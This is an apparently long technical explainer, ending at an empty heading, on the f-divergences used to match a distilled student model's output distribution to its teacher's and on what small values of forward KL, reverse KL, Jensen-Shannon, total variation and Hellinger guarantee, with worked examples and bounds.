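# Matching a student model's output distribution to its teacher's with f-divergences: which ones are used and what they guarantee

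## Teachers, students and the measures used to compare them

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student usually learns from the teacher's whole output distribution, the probability that the teacher gives to every possible answer, rather than from its top answer alone. Training therefore needs a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. Most of the measures in use are f-divergences, the best known of which are the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, total variation and the Jensen-Shannon divergence. They penalise different mistakes, so the choice of measure can change which student training produces and what a good score means.

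### What the student copies, and why

An image classifier computes a raw score for each class, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. The wrong classes get some probability too, and Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) argued in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* that these small numbers are worth copying because they contain information that the correct label alone does not. For example, a good classifier gives a photograph of a BMW very little chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times higher than its chance of being a carrot.

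At each step, a language model takes in a context, meaning the prompt and the tokens (words or pieces of words) written so far, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the context, and runs the model again. The model therefore has a separate output distribution for each context, and generating a 500-token response uses 500 of them.

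Researchers first copied models to make smaller ones. Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) compressed large ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models, into "smaller, faster models". Ba and Caruana later wrote in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* that the small networks often matched the ensembles' accuracy with a thousandth of the parameters. Hinton and colleagues called their version distillation. In a speech recogniser, their single student classified 60.8% of audio frames correctly, compared with 61.1% for the ten-network ensemble it copied and 58.9% for a network of the same size trained normally.

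Developers of language models now use distillation for several purposes. *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) mentions pretraining lightweight models and strengthening reasoning after pretraining. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) adds two purposes that have little to do with size: merging several specialists into one model, and teaching a model to perform a task without the extra prompt text it first needed. A smaller student can also speed up generation, either by replacing the teacher or by drafting several tokens that the teacher checks in one pass.

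Other people fit a second model because they want to be able to read it. Armstrong and Gilad-Bachrach, in *Robust Model Compression Using Deep Hypotheses*, count comprehensibility beside efficiency among the benefits of a compact model. A person can follow a small decision tree from top to bottom, which nobody can do with the large network whose outputs the tree imitates. A stand-in of this kind is a surrogate. (Whether it explains the original is a separate matter from whether its outputs match.)

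### The f-divergences

Fix one context, and write *p* for the teacher's distribution and *q* for the student's. An f-divergence has the form

$$D_f(p \parallel q) = \sum_i q_i \, f\!\left(\frac{p_i}{q_i}\right)$$

where *f* is a convex function with *f*(1) = 0. To compute it, take each possible output, divide the teacher's probability by the student's to get a ratio *t*, apply *f*, and average the results using the student's probabilities as weights.

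The two conditions on *f*, that it is convex and that *f*(1) = 0, make this a measure of difference. Where the models give an output the same probability, *t* is 1 and the output contributes nothing. *f*(*t*) can be negative for other outputs, but the divergence is never negative overall. By Jensen's inequality, the average of *f*(*t*) under the student's probabilities is at least *f* of the average *t*. That average *t* is the sum of the teacher's probabilities, which is 1, so the divergence is at least *f*(1), or zero. Sason and Verdú (2015) add in *f-Divergence Inequalities* that if *f* is strictly convex at 1, the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

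Alfréd Rényi introduced f-divergences in 1961, in the paper that also introduced Rényi entropy. Csiszár (1963), Morimoto (1963), and Ali and Silvey (1966) studied them independently, and much of the literature, including *Curvature functionals on convex bodies* (2022), credits these later authors with the idea.

Five members matter for distillation:

| Divergence | $f(t)$ | Written out | Largest value |
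|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | $t \ln t$ | $\sum p \ln (p/q)$ | infinite |
| Reverse KL | $-\ln t$ | $\sum q \ln (q/p)$ | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon | $\tfrac12\left[t \ln t - (t+1)\ln\tfrac{t+1}{2}\right]$ | $\tfrac12 \sum p \ln (p/m) + \tfrac12 \sum q \ln (q/m)$, with $m = (p+q)/2$ | $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12 \lvert t-1 \rvert$ | $\tfrac12 \sum \lvert p-q \rvert$ | 1 |
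| Squared Hellinger | $\tfrac12 (\sqrt{t}-1)^2$ | $\tfrac12 \sum (\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q})^2$ | 1 |

The logarithms are natural, so KL and Jensen-Shannon divergences are in nats. Dividing by ln 2 converts them to bits, and the maximum Jensen-Shannon divergence is 1 bit.

Forward KL averages the log-ratio over the teacher's probabilities, and reverse KL averages it over the student's. Exchanging the two models always yields another f-divergence, with *t f*(1/*t*) in place of *f*(*t*), as *Symmetry Guarantees Statistic Recovery in Variational Inference* (2026) sets out. This replacement turns *t* ln *t* into −ln *t*. It leaves the functions in the last three rows unchanged, so those measures are symmetric.

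Papers differ in the constant they put in front of *f*, so anyone copying the function should check it, especially for Jensen-Shannon. *f-Divergence Minimization for Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) and *f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016) both define Jensen-Shannon with a factor of 1/2 on each KL term but list an *f* without those factors, so the function gives twice the defined value. Sason and Verdú omit the factors from both the definition and the function, which is consistent but still gives twice the usual value. *Csiszár indices and interpolating copulas* (2026) also uses the doubled Jensen-Shannon function, and it uses |*t* − 1| for total variation, which then ranges from 0 to 2. Squared Hellinger also appears both with and without a factor of 1/2.

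Adding any multiple of (*t* − 1) to *f* doesn't change the divergence, because that term averages to zero, so *t* ln *t* and *t* ln *t* − *t* + 1 both define forward KL. Doubling *f*, however, doubles the divergence. *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* (2020) gives the second derivative of the conventional Jensen-Shannon function at *t* = 1 as 1/4, whereas for KL in either direction it is 1. Jensen-Shannon should therefore be about a quarter of the KL when two distributions are close. A paper that reports about half is probably using a doubled Jensen-Shannon function.

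### Three tokens, two students

Suppose only three next tokens are possible in some context, and the teacher gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Student A gives 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, which ranks the tokens correctly but puts too much probability on the top one. Student B gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0, which matches the teacher on the top token but drops the rarest one.

| Divergence from the teacher | Student A (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) | Student B (0.6, 0.4, 0) |
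|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.105 | infinite |
| Reverse KL | 0.092 | 0.115 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.024 | 0.038 |
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.024 | 0.054 |

For student A the forward KL is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.15) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) = −0.1726 + 0.2079 + 0.0693, or about 0.105. The reverse KL is about 0.092. The quarter rule is accurate here, since Jensen-Shannon falls between a quarter of the reverse KL (0.023) and a quarter of the forward KL (0.026).

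Student B is the better copy by total variation, since it misplaces a tenth of the probability while A misplaces a fifth. A is the better copy by every other measure in the table, and by a very wide margin under forward KL.

Most of the disagreement comes from the third token. Sason and Verdú extend the definition to cover zeros. If the student gives an output zero probability, that output's contribution to the divergence is the teacher's probability for it times the limit of *f*(*t*)/*t* as *t* grows without bound. The limit is infinite for forward KL, zero for reverse KL, ½ ln 2 (about 0.347) for Jensen-Shannon, and ½ for total variation and squared Hellinger. The third token therefore accounts for 0.035 of B's Jensen-Shannon score of 0.038 and none of its reverse KL, which comes entirely from the surplus on the second token. If instead the student gives probability to an output that has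 zero probability under the teacher, reverse KL is infinite and the output adds nothing to forward KL.

Apart from rounding, a softmax never produces an exact zero, so in practice the infinite forward KL becomes a large finite number. If a millionth of probability moves from B's second token to its third, the forward KL drops to about 1.06, still ten times A's.

These differences also affect training. Nowozin and colleagues fitted a single bell curve to a mixture of bell curves, which it cannot match exactly, using five different divergences, and scored each fit under all five. Under each divergence, the fit trained with it had the lowest, and therefore best, score. On forward KL, the forward-KL fit scored 0.281 and the reverse-KL fit 0.352. On reverse KL, they scored 0.342 and 0.241. A student's good score under one divergence is therefore weak evidence of how it compares with other students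 under another.

### From one context to many

Everything so far concerns a single context, and a model has to perform in a great many. The usual procedure is to compute the divergence separately in each context and then average:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim d}\left[\, D_f\big(p(\cdot \mid c) \parallel q(\cdot \mid c)\big) \right]$$

*c* is a context and *d* is whatever process supplies the contexts. Song and Zheng use this form, with an optional weight on each context, as a common framework for distillation methods.

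One could instead pool each model's outputs across all contexts and compare the two pooled distributions, but this is an easier test to pass. Suppose two yes-or-no questions come up equally often. The teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on the first and 0.1 on the second, while the student gives it 0.1 on the first and 0.9 on the second. Each model answers "yes" half the time overall, so every f-divergence between the pooled distributions is zero. Yet on each question the forward KL is 1.76 nats and the total variation is 0.80. Because f-divergences are jointly convex in the two distributions, the pooled divergence can never exceed the average of the per-context divergences over the same contexts. A low average therefore guarantees a low pooled divergence, but not the reverse.

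Some methods can only compare outputs pooled across inputs. The f-GAN method of Nowozin and colleagues, for example, trains a network to turn random noise into images that resemble a dataset. No noise vector has a correct image, so a second network estimates the divergence from samples of the generated images and the dataset. Distillation allows comparison on each input, because one can run the teacher and student on the same context and read off both distributions.

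Comparing the full distributions takes a lot of computation when the vocabulary is large, so many implementations sum over fewer tokens. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (2026) describes two shortcuts, which score either only the token the student sampled or only the student's *k* most likely tokens. Zucchet and Linderman distinguish two ways to handle the probability that the second shortcut leaves out, either rescaling the kept tokens' probabilities to sum to one or grouping all the other tokens into a single bucket.

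The choice between rescaling and using a leftover bucket can change the divergence greatly. If we keep the top two tokens of the three-token example and rescale, the teacher becomes (0.667, 0.333), student B stays at (0.6, 0.4), and B's forward KL falls from infinity to 0.009. With a leftover bucket, it remains infinite. Results from two papers can therefore differ this much even when both report "forward KL".

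### On-policy and off-policy contexts

The average also depends on where the contexts come from. In on-policy training, they come from responses the student generates, and the teacher supplies its distribution at each point. In off-policy training, they come from the teacher's responses or from a fixed dataset. Song and Zheng use a mathematical solution to illustrate the case for on-policy contexts. Once the student has made a wrong step, the teacher's own solution no longer describes how to continue. An on-policy method queries the teacher at the mistaken step.

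Song and Zheng define "on-policy" strictly. They count responses from an earlier version of the student as off-policy for the current one, even if the teacher scores them again, because the current student might no longer generate them. They reserve the term "offline" for learning from a fixed collection. In practice, many training runs mix sources or keep using a batch of generated responses while the student changes.

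The source of contexts and the divergence are separate choices, though the literature often presents them together. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives reverse KL at every token as the default on-policy objective, and *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) lists forward KL and Jensen-Shannon as common alternatives. Zucchet and Linderman explain the pairing algebraically. The log-ratio of two models' probabilities for a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. Averaging that sum over responses from one of the models gives the KL between whole responses, which equals the sum of per-token KLs in contexts written by that same model. Reverse KL averages over the student's responses, so its contexts are on-policy, while forward KL averages over the teacher's, so its contexts are off-policy.

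When the divergence is defined over whole responses, choosing it also determines the contexts in which the student and teacher are compared. With a token-by-token objective, any divergence can be combined with any source of contexts, and an experiment has to vary the two independently to separate their effects.

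## What a small value of each divergence guarantees

A student rarely matches its teacher exactly, so some divergence remains after training converges. A small remaining value is informative only if it rules out particular differences between the two models. Which differences it rules out depends on the divergence used, although all f-divergences share a few properties. The guarantees are simplest for a single context and weaken quickly over a whole response, which involves hundreds of contexts.

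### Properties that all f-divergences share

An f-divergence is never negative, and a value of zero guarantees identical distributions only if *f* is strictly convex at 1. This means that whenever two different values of *t* have a weighted average of 1, the same weighted average of *f* at those values is greater than *f*(1). All five measures defined earlier meet this condition, including total variation, whose *f* has a corner at 1.

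The function *f*(*t*) = max(*t* − 2, 0) is convex and zero at *t* = 1, but it does not meet this condition. The divergence it defines is zero whenever no output is more than twice as probable under the teacher as under the student. In the three-token example, student A gave (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) and the teacher gave (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), so the divergence would be zero even though the distributions differ.

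f-divergences are jointly convex, which is why a pooled divergence can't exceed the per-context average. For a single teacher in one context, joint convexity also means that averaging two students' probabilities gives a student whose divergence is no higher than the average of theirs. The loss therefore has no local minima that aren't global as a function of the student's probabilities, though it can have them as a function of the network's weights.

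Most of the guarantees below rest on the data-processing inequality. If samples from the teacher and the student go through the same procedure, even a random one, no f-divergence between the distributions of the results can exceed the same divergence between the original output distributions.

This follows from the convexity of *f*. When a procedure merges two outputs into one, perhaps because they are two spellings of the same answer, the merged ratio *t* is the average of the two old ratios, weighted by the student's probabilities. By convexity, *f* of that average is at most the same weighted average of *f* at the old ratios, so merging can't raise the divergence. A random procedure can be split into two steps. The first pairs each output with the procedure's result. Both models' probabilities for a pair contain the same factor, the probability of that result given the output, which cancels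 in the ratio, so the divergence stays the same. The second step discards the original output, which merges pairs and so can't raise the divergence.

In the three-token example, merging the second and third tokens turns the teacher into (0.6, 0.4). It also turns Student B from (0.6, 0.4, 0) into (0.6, 0.4), so every divergence between B and the teacher drops to zero, even the forward KL, which was infinite. B is therefore a poor copy only for uses that need to distinguish those two tokens. Student A's scores don't change, because the two merged tokens had the same ratio of student to teacher probability.

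When a shortcut compares only the top *k* tokens and groups the rest into a leftover bucket, that grouping is also a merge, so the resulting score is a lower bound on the full divergence. If the shortcut instead rescales the probabilities of the kept tokens, the score can be higher or lower than the full divergence, because rescaling is not a merge.

The inequality covers procedures applied to a draw from the distribution, but not operations on the distribution itself. For example, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to one, which raises student A's forward KL from 0.105 to 0.220. A divergence measured at one temperature therefore does not bound the divergence at another, including the limit of temperature zero, where the most probable token is always chosen.

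### Total variation

Total variation has the most direct meaning of the five. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \max_E \, \lvert p(E) - q(E) \rvert$$

If the total variation between the teacher and the student is 0.03, the probabilities they assign to any set of outputs, such as all the tokens that could begin a refusal, differ by at most three percentage points. The gap is largest for the set of outputs to which the teacher assigns more probability than the student does. The teacher's surplus on that set equals its deficit on all the other outputs, so the largest gap is half the sum of the absolute differences over all outputs, which is the total variation.

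A similar bound holds for average scores. If a score *g* always lies between *a* and *b*, then

$$\lvert \mathbb{E}_p[g] - \mathbb{E}_q[g] \rvert \le (b-a)\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$$

If graders mark outputs from 0 to 10 and the total variation between the two models is 0.03, the models' expected marks differ by at most 0.3. This bound is proportional to the range of possible values. If a bad output can cost up to a million dollars, a total variation of 0.001 still allows the expected costs to differ by a thousand dollars. If the cost has no upper limit, a small total variation does not bound the difference.

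Total variation is also the smallest possible probability that paired draws from the two models disagree. The pairs come from a coupling, which is a way of drawing from both models at once that preserves each model's own distribution. The two draws can agree on a given output with probability at most the smaller of *p* and *q*. For student A, these smaller values add up to 0.6 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.8, so the draws disagree with probability at least 0.2, which is the total variation. A coupling can reach this minimum. With probability 0.8, it draws one token in proportion to the smaller values and gives it to both models. Otherwise, it draws each model's token from what is left of that model's distribution. Those tokens always differ, because the student has only the first token left and the teacher has only the second and third.

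This best case requires the two models to share their randomness. Two independent draws from the teacher and student A disagree 47% of the time, and even two independent draws from the teacher disagree 54% of the time. Disagreement between separately sampled answers is thus a poor estimate of total variation. (Speculative decoding, in which the teacher checks tokens drafted by a smaller model, arranges the draws so that the chance of rejecting a drafted token is the total variation.)

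Total variation also limits how well anyone can guess which model produced a single output. If the two models are equally likely to have produced it, the best possible guesser is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, or 60% of the time for student A. Guessing gets easier with more outputs from the same model, so a small total variation doesn't make a student indistinguishable from its teacher over prolonged use.

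### KL in each direction

KL has no such direct reading, but a small KL implies a small total variation. Two inequalities convert one into the other:

$$\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}} \quad \text{(Pinsker)} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}}} \quad \text{(Bretagnolle-Huber)}$$

Because total variation is symmetric, both bounds hold for forward and reverse KL, and the smaller KL gives the tighter bound. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) lists them in this form and notes that Pinsker's inequality is vacuous once KL reaches 2, because total variation never exceeds 1. *On f-Divergences* (2018) states them in terms of the summed absolute difference, which is twice total variation, so its constants differ.

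| KL (nats) | Pinsker: TV at most | Bretagnolle-Huber: TV at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.224 | 0.308 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.627 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.795 |
| 2 | 1 (no information) | 0.930 |
| 5 | 1 (no information) | 0.997 |

Pinsker's inequality gives the tighter bound on total variation when KL is below about 1.59 nats, and the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality gives the tighter one above that. Pinsker's bound is proportional to the square root of KL, so reducing KL a hundredfold reduces the bound only tenfold.

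The proof of Pinsker's inequality starts with data processing. Choose an event that has probability *a* under the teacher and *b* under the student, and merge everything else. The KL between the full distributions is at least the KL between these two-outcome distributions, which is

$$a \ln \frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b} = \int_b^a \frac{a-t}{t(1-t)}\,dt \;\ge\; 4\int_b^a (a-t)\,dt = 2(a-b)^2$$

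The middle step uses *t*(1 − *t*) ≤ 1/4. Choosing the event with the largest gap between *a* and *b* makes *a* − *b* the total variation, and the inequality follows. The bound is nearly exact when *a* and *b* are close to one half. For rare events, *t*(1 − *t*) is tiny, so the KL can be far above 2(*a* − *b*)².

The Bretagnolle-Huber bound follows from two inequalities on the overlap between the models, which is the sum of √(*pq*) over all outputs. The overlap is also the average of √(*q*/*p*) over the teacher's outputs, so by Jensen's inequality it is at least *e*^(−KL/2). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, total variation is at most √(1 − overlap²). Together, these show that total variation is at most √(1 − *e*^(−KL)).

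Total variation does not bound forward KL in general. Student B had a total variation of 0.10 and an infinite forward KL. If the student's smallest probability for any output is *q*min, then forward KL is at most ln(1 + 2TV²/*q*min), but this rarely helps with a large vocabulary. Among 100,000 tokens, the smallest probability is at most 0.00001. Even if *q*min is that large, a total variation of 0.01 guarantees only that forward KL is at most about 3.04 nats.

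Unlike total variation, a finite KL guarantees something about which outputs are possible. If forward KL is finite, the student gives some probability to every output the teacher can produce, and if reverse KL is finite, it gives none to outputs the teacher can never produce. Both are normally finite for language models, so finiteness alone is a weak guarantee. The size of the KL limits how far the student's distribution can be from the teacher's.

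The rarer a kind of output is under the teacher, the less a small forward KL protects it. If forward KL is 0.1, the two-outcome formula implies that a kind of output the teacher produces 10% of the time must have a probability of at least 1.6% under the student. For a kind that the teacher produces once in a thousand outputs, the student's probability could be lower than the teacher's by a factor of *e* to the power 101, so in practice the student might never produce it.

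### Jensen-Shannon and squared Hellinger

Jensen-Shannon divergence is always finite. The equal mixture of teacher and student gives each output at least half the probability that either model gives it, so no log-ratio in the formula can exceed ln 2. In the guessing game, if a fair coin picks the model, the divergence is the average information that one output gives about which model was picked. At its maximum of ln 2, or one bit, a single output is enough to identify the model with certainty.

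It is tied to total variation from both sides:

$$\tfrac12 \mathrm{TV}^2 \le \mathrm{JS} \le \mathrm{TV}\ln 2$$

A Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.01 puts total variation between 0.014 and 0.141. A small total variation also guarantees a small Jensen-Shannon divergence, but not a small KL divergence. Because the Jensen-Shannon divergence is bounded, it can be 0.01 even when the student gives zero probability to something the teacher occasionally outputs.

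The square root of Jensen-Shannon is a metric, meaning that it is symmetric, is zero only for identical distributions, and satisfies the triangle inequality. The triangle inequality is useful when developers distil a student from a model that is itself a student. Suppose an original teacher answers "yes" with probability 0.5, the intermediate model with probability 0.1, and the final student with probability 0.01:

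| Measure | Teacher to intermediate | Intermediate to final | Sum of the two | Teacher to final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.511 | 0.144 | 0.655 | 1.614 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.102 | 0.022 | 0.124 | 0.193 |
| Square root of Jensen-Shannon | 0.319 | 0.150 | 0.469 | 0.440 |
| Total variation | 0.400 | 0.090 | 0.490 | 0.490 |

When a model is distilled in two stages, the forward KL from the original teacher to the final student can be well over twice the sum of the forward KLs at each stage, so a small divergence at each stage doesn't guarantee a small one overall. Jensen-Shannon divergence also violates the triangle inequality, but its square root satisfies it. Total variation is a metric, so it satisfies the inequality without a square root.

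Squared Hellinger has much the same strengths as Jensen-Shannon. Its square root is also a metric, and when its value is *h*, total variation lies between *h* and √(*h*(2 − *h*)). For *n* independent draws from each model, the squared Hellinger between the joint distributions is 1 − (1 − *h*)*ⁿ*.

### A one-in-a-million event

The divergences differ most over behaviour that is rare in one model. Suppose the teacher does something, such as printing a password, with probability one in a million, and the student does it 1% of the time. If we merge everything else into a second outcome, the data processing inequality implies that each divergence between the resulting two-outcome distributions is the lowest it can be for any full distributions with those probabilities. The second column swaps the two probabilities.

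| Divergence | Teacher 0.0001%, student 1% | Teacher 1%, student 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Forward KL | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| Reverse KL | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.0035 | 0.0035 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.0049 | 0.0049 |

A student can thus show a dangerous behaviour ten thousand times as often as its teacher while total variation and forward KL are both only 0.01, which most people would consider a close match.

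Forward KL averages the log-ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's over the teacher's outputs. The event's log-ratio is large in magnitude, at ln(0.000001/0.01) = −9.21, but it gets a weight of only one in a million because the teacher produces the event that rarely. Nearly all of the score comes from ordinary outputs, to which the student gives about 1% less probability than the teacher does. Each of these has a log-ratio of about ln(1/0.99), or 0.010.

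Reverse KL is an average over the student's outputs. The event makes up 1% of them and has a log ratio of ln(10,000) = 9.21, so it adds 0.092 to the average. The ordinary outputs subtract 0.010, because the student gives them slightly too little probability, which leaves 0.082. If the teacher's probability were one in a trillion instead, reverse KL would rise to 0.220 while forward KL stayed at 0.010. Reverse KL grows without limit as the teacher's probability falls, but only logarithmically.

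When the student loses a behaviour that the teacher shows 1% of the time, forward KL instead gives the larger score, and reverse KL barely changes.

A student that scores 0.01 could produce the teacher's one-in-a-million event at most 1.0% of the time under total variation or forward KL, about 2.9% under Jensen-Shannon, and about 0.16% under reverse KL. Reverse KL gives the tightest limit, but 0.16% is still about 1,600 times the teacher's rate. Anyone worried about a specific rare behaviour would do better to test for it directly than to rely on a small divergence of any kind.

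### From tokens to whole responses

Training usually compares next-token distributions, whereas users receive whole responses. For KL, the link between the two is exact, because the log-ratio for a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. Write a response as *y* = (*y*₁, …, *y*_T), with the last token marking the end, and write *y*_{<t} for the tokens before position *t*. To average the sum over the teacher's responses, hold the first *t* − 1 tokens fixed and average over the next one, which gives the forward KL between the two next-token distributions in that context. Adding up the positions gives the chain rule:

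$$\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim p}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \parallel q(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Exchanging the models gives the rule for reverse KL, with contexts from the student.

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, point out that these are the two exact decompositions. The crossed pairings generally equal neither whole-response KL. For example, suppose the teacher begins with token A 90% of the time and B otherwise, while the student begins with each half the time. After A, both models stop. After B, the teacher continues with X 90% of the time and Y otherwise, and the student does the opposite. Summing the per-token KLs gives four different totals:

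| Token-level measure | Contexts from the teacher | Contexts from the student |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.544 | 1.247 |
| Reverse KL | 0.687 | 1.390 |

The forward KL between whole responses is 0.544, and the reverse KL is 1.390. The other two totals can be used as losses, but putting them into Pinsker's inequality doesn't give a valid bound on whole responses. Some papers also average over length. Piskorz and colleagues, for instance, divide each response's total by its number of tokens, and a small average per token can still mean a large total when the response is long.

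In practice, people have to estimate the total, because calculating it exactly would mean summing over infinitely many possible strings (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025, *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*). The simplest estimator averages the whole-response log-ratio over some sampled responses. It is right on average but noisy, and it can come out negative because a sampled response may be more probable under the student. A better estimator, based on the chain rule, samples responses in the same way but sums over the entire vocabulary at each position instead of using only the sampled token. Each term is then a KL between next-token distributions, which can't be negative, and Amini and colleagues proved that the variance is never higher than the simple estimator's. When they compared a GPT-2 model before and after fine-tuning it to write positive film reviews,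 this method gave the most stable estimates of those they tried.

The chain rule applies to the divergence's value, but training follows its gradient. Changing the student alters both its next-token probabilities and the contexts it later reaches. On-policy methods usually ignore the second effect and treat the sampled contexts as fixed, so their update is generally not the full gradient of whole-response reverse KL, as Piskorz and colleagues note. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) shows that the full gradient also depends on how closely the two models agree on later tokens. It is equivalent to the gradient of token-level reverse KL with an altered teacher, one that gives extra probability to tokens after which the models agree closely. A low whole-response KL carries the same guarantee whichever gradient produced it, but token-level training doesn't minimize it directly.

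### The mixture in whole-response Jensen-Shannon

Jensen-Shannon also splits exactly into token-by-token terms, but it is easy to get the terms wrong. Wen and colleagues proved the exact decompositions of forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon as the first part of their Theorem 1. Their main text describes the mixture as *m* = ½*p* + ½*q*, and a programmer could easily apply that formula to the next-token probabilities at each step. In the appendix, however, *m* is the equal mixture of the probabilities of whole responses. Its next-token distribution is

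$$m(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = w\,p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) + (1-w)\,q(y_t \mid y_{<t}), \qquad w = \frac{p(y_{<t})}{p(y_{<t}) + q(y_{<t})}$$

The weight *w* is the probability that the context came from the teacher when each response is sampled from the teacher or the student with equal probability. It is one half for the first token. In the example above, the context B has probability 0.1 under the teacher and 0.5 under the student, so the mixture for the second token is one-sixth teacher and five-sixths student. With these weights, the terms sum to 0.167, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between whole responses. With equal weights at both steps, they sum to 0.212.

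The difference is larger over long responses. Whole-response Jensen-Shannon cannot exceed ln 2, but an equal-weight score of 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over 500 tokens. The correct weights prevent this because the longer the text so far, the easier it is to tell which model wrote it. On the teacher's contexts, *w* tends towards 1, so the mixture becomes almost identical to the teacher and later tokens add little. The equal-weight version is a reasonable token-level loss, but its sum is not the divergence between responses.

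### Errors over 500 tokens

The second part of the theorem covers total variation, for which the sum over tokens is only an upper bound:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) \le \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim p}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(p(\cdot \mid y_{<t}),\, q(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Wen and colleagues derive this bound by adding and subtracting a term at each step and applying the triangle inequality. A coupling argument is easier to picture. Both models generate a response at the same time, with their draws paired to agree as often as possible. While the two responses are still identical, the chance that they differ at the next token is the total variation in that context. The sum of these chances bounds the probability that the responses ever differ. The two responses share a given context no more often than either model alone would produce it, so the bound holds with contexts from the teacher or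 from the student. Wen and colleagues average the two versions to make the calculation more robust.

Suppose total variation averages 0.01 per token over a 500-token response. The bound for the whole response is then 5, which is uninformative because total variation can't exceed 1. An average KL of 0.01 per token guarantees little more. It adds up to 5 nats, so total variation is at most 1.58 by Pinsker's inequality and at most 0.997 by Bretagnolle-Huber.

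A total variation of 0.01 per token can leave the student's distribution over whole responses almost completely separate from the teacher's or fairly close to it. Suppose the student has a 1% chance at every step of inserting a token that the teacher never uses, and otherwise matches the teacher. The chance that the token appears somewhere in 500 steps is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.993, which is also the total variation between whole responses. Now suppose each of the 500 tokens is an independent choice between two options, and the first has probability 0.50 under the teacher and 0.51 under the student. Total variation per token is still 0.01, but the KL divergence is only 0.0002 per token, or 0.10 in total, and the total variation between whole responses is about 0.18.

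A meaningful guarantee for long responses requires a much smaller error. To guarantee a whole-response total variation below 0.1 over 500 tokens, the average total variation per token must be below 0.0002, or the average KL per token must be below 0.00004 with the matching contexts. With a crossed pairing, one has to apply Pinsker's inequality to each token separately and add the results, which lowers the required average KL to 0.00000008 per token, 500 times smaller.

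These figures apply to the exact text, but two responses can give the same answer in different words. If the same program extracts the final answer from each model's response, the data processing inequality implies that the divergence between the answer distributions is at most the divergence between the full-response distributions. It may be far smaller, but measuring how much smaller requires comparing the answers themselves.

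## The case for forward KL: cover everything the teacher might say

*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that forward KL was the standard objective in early distillation work. The argument for it is that a student should keep every output the teacher might produce. Software can discard a poor option later, by sampling more cautiously or by checking answers, but it can hardly recover an option that the student gives almost no probability. Forward KL is also practical because a developer can minimise it directly from the teacher's text, without access to the teacher's probabilities.

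### Cross-entropy and teacher samples

Forward KL splits into two terms:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q) = -\sum_i p_i \ln q_i \; - \; H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers and language models. The second is the teacher's entropy, which the student can't change, so minimising the cross-entropy also minimises forward KL. For student A in the three-token example, the cross-entropy is 1.003 and the teacher's entropy is 0.898, so the forward KL is 0.105.

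Because the cross-entropy is an average over the teacher's outputs, a developer can estimate it by drawing a token from the teacher and computing −ln *q* for that token. Zhao, Xin and colleagues point out in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) that ordinary finetuning on text the teacher wrote is therefore a sampled version of forward KL. Pretraining fits the same description if we treat the writers of the training text as the teacher. A developer who has only text can minimise forward KL but can't tell how much of it remains, because they can't work out the teacher's entropy from samples.

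Sampling also adds noise. For student A, the loss on one token is 0.22, 1.90 or 3.00, depending on which token the teacher draws, and its standard deviation is about as large as its mean. Using the teacher's full distribution removes this noise. *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for classifiers, replacing each single label with the true class probabilities leaves the expected loss unchanged and never raises the variance of the loss.

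The forward KL loss grows without limit as the student's probability for one of the teacher's outputs approaches zero. It grows only logarithmically, so the gradient is a better guide to what happens in training. With a softmax, the derivative of the loss with respect to a token's raw score, or logit, is *q* − *p*, the student's probability minus the teacher's. If the teacher gives a token 10% and the student gives it almost nothing, the upward push on its logit is about 0.1, however small the student's probability becomes. Training with forward KL therefore keeps pushing up the probability of tokens that the student has dropped.

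### Soft labels and temperature

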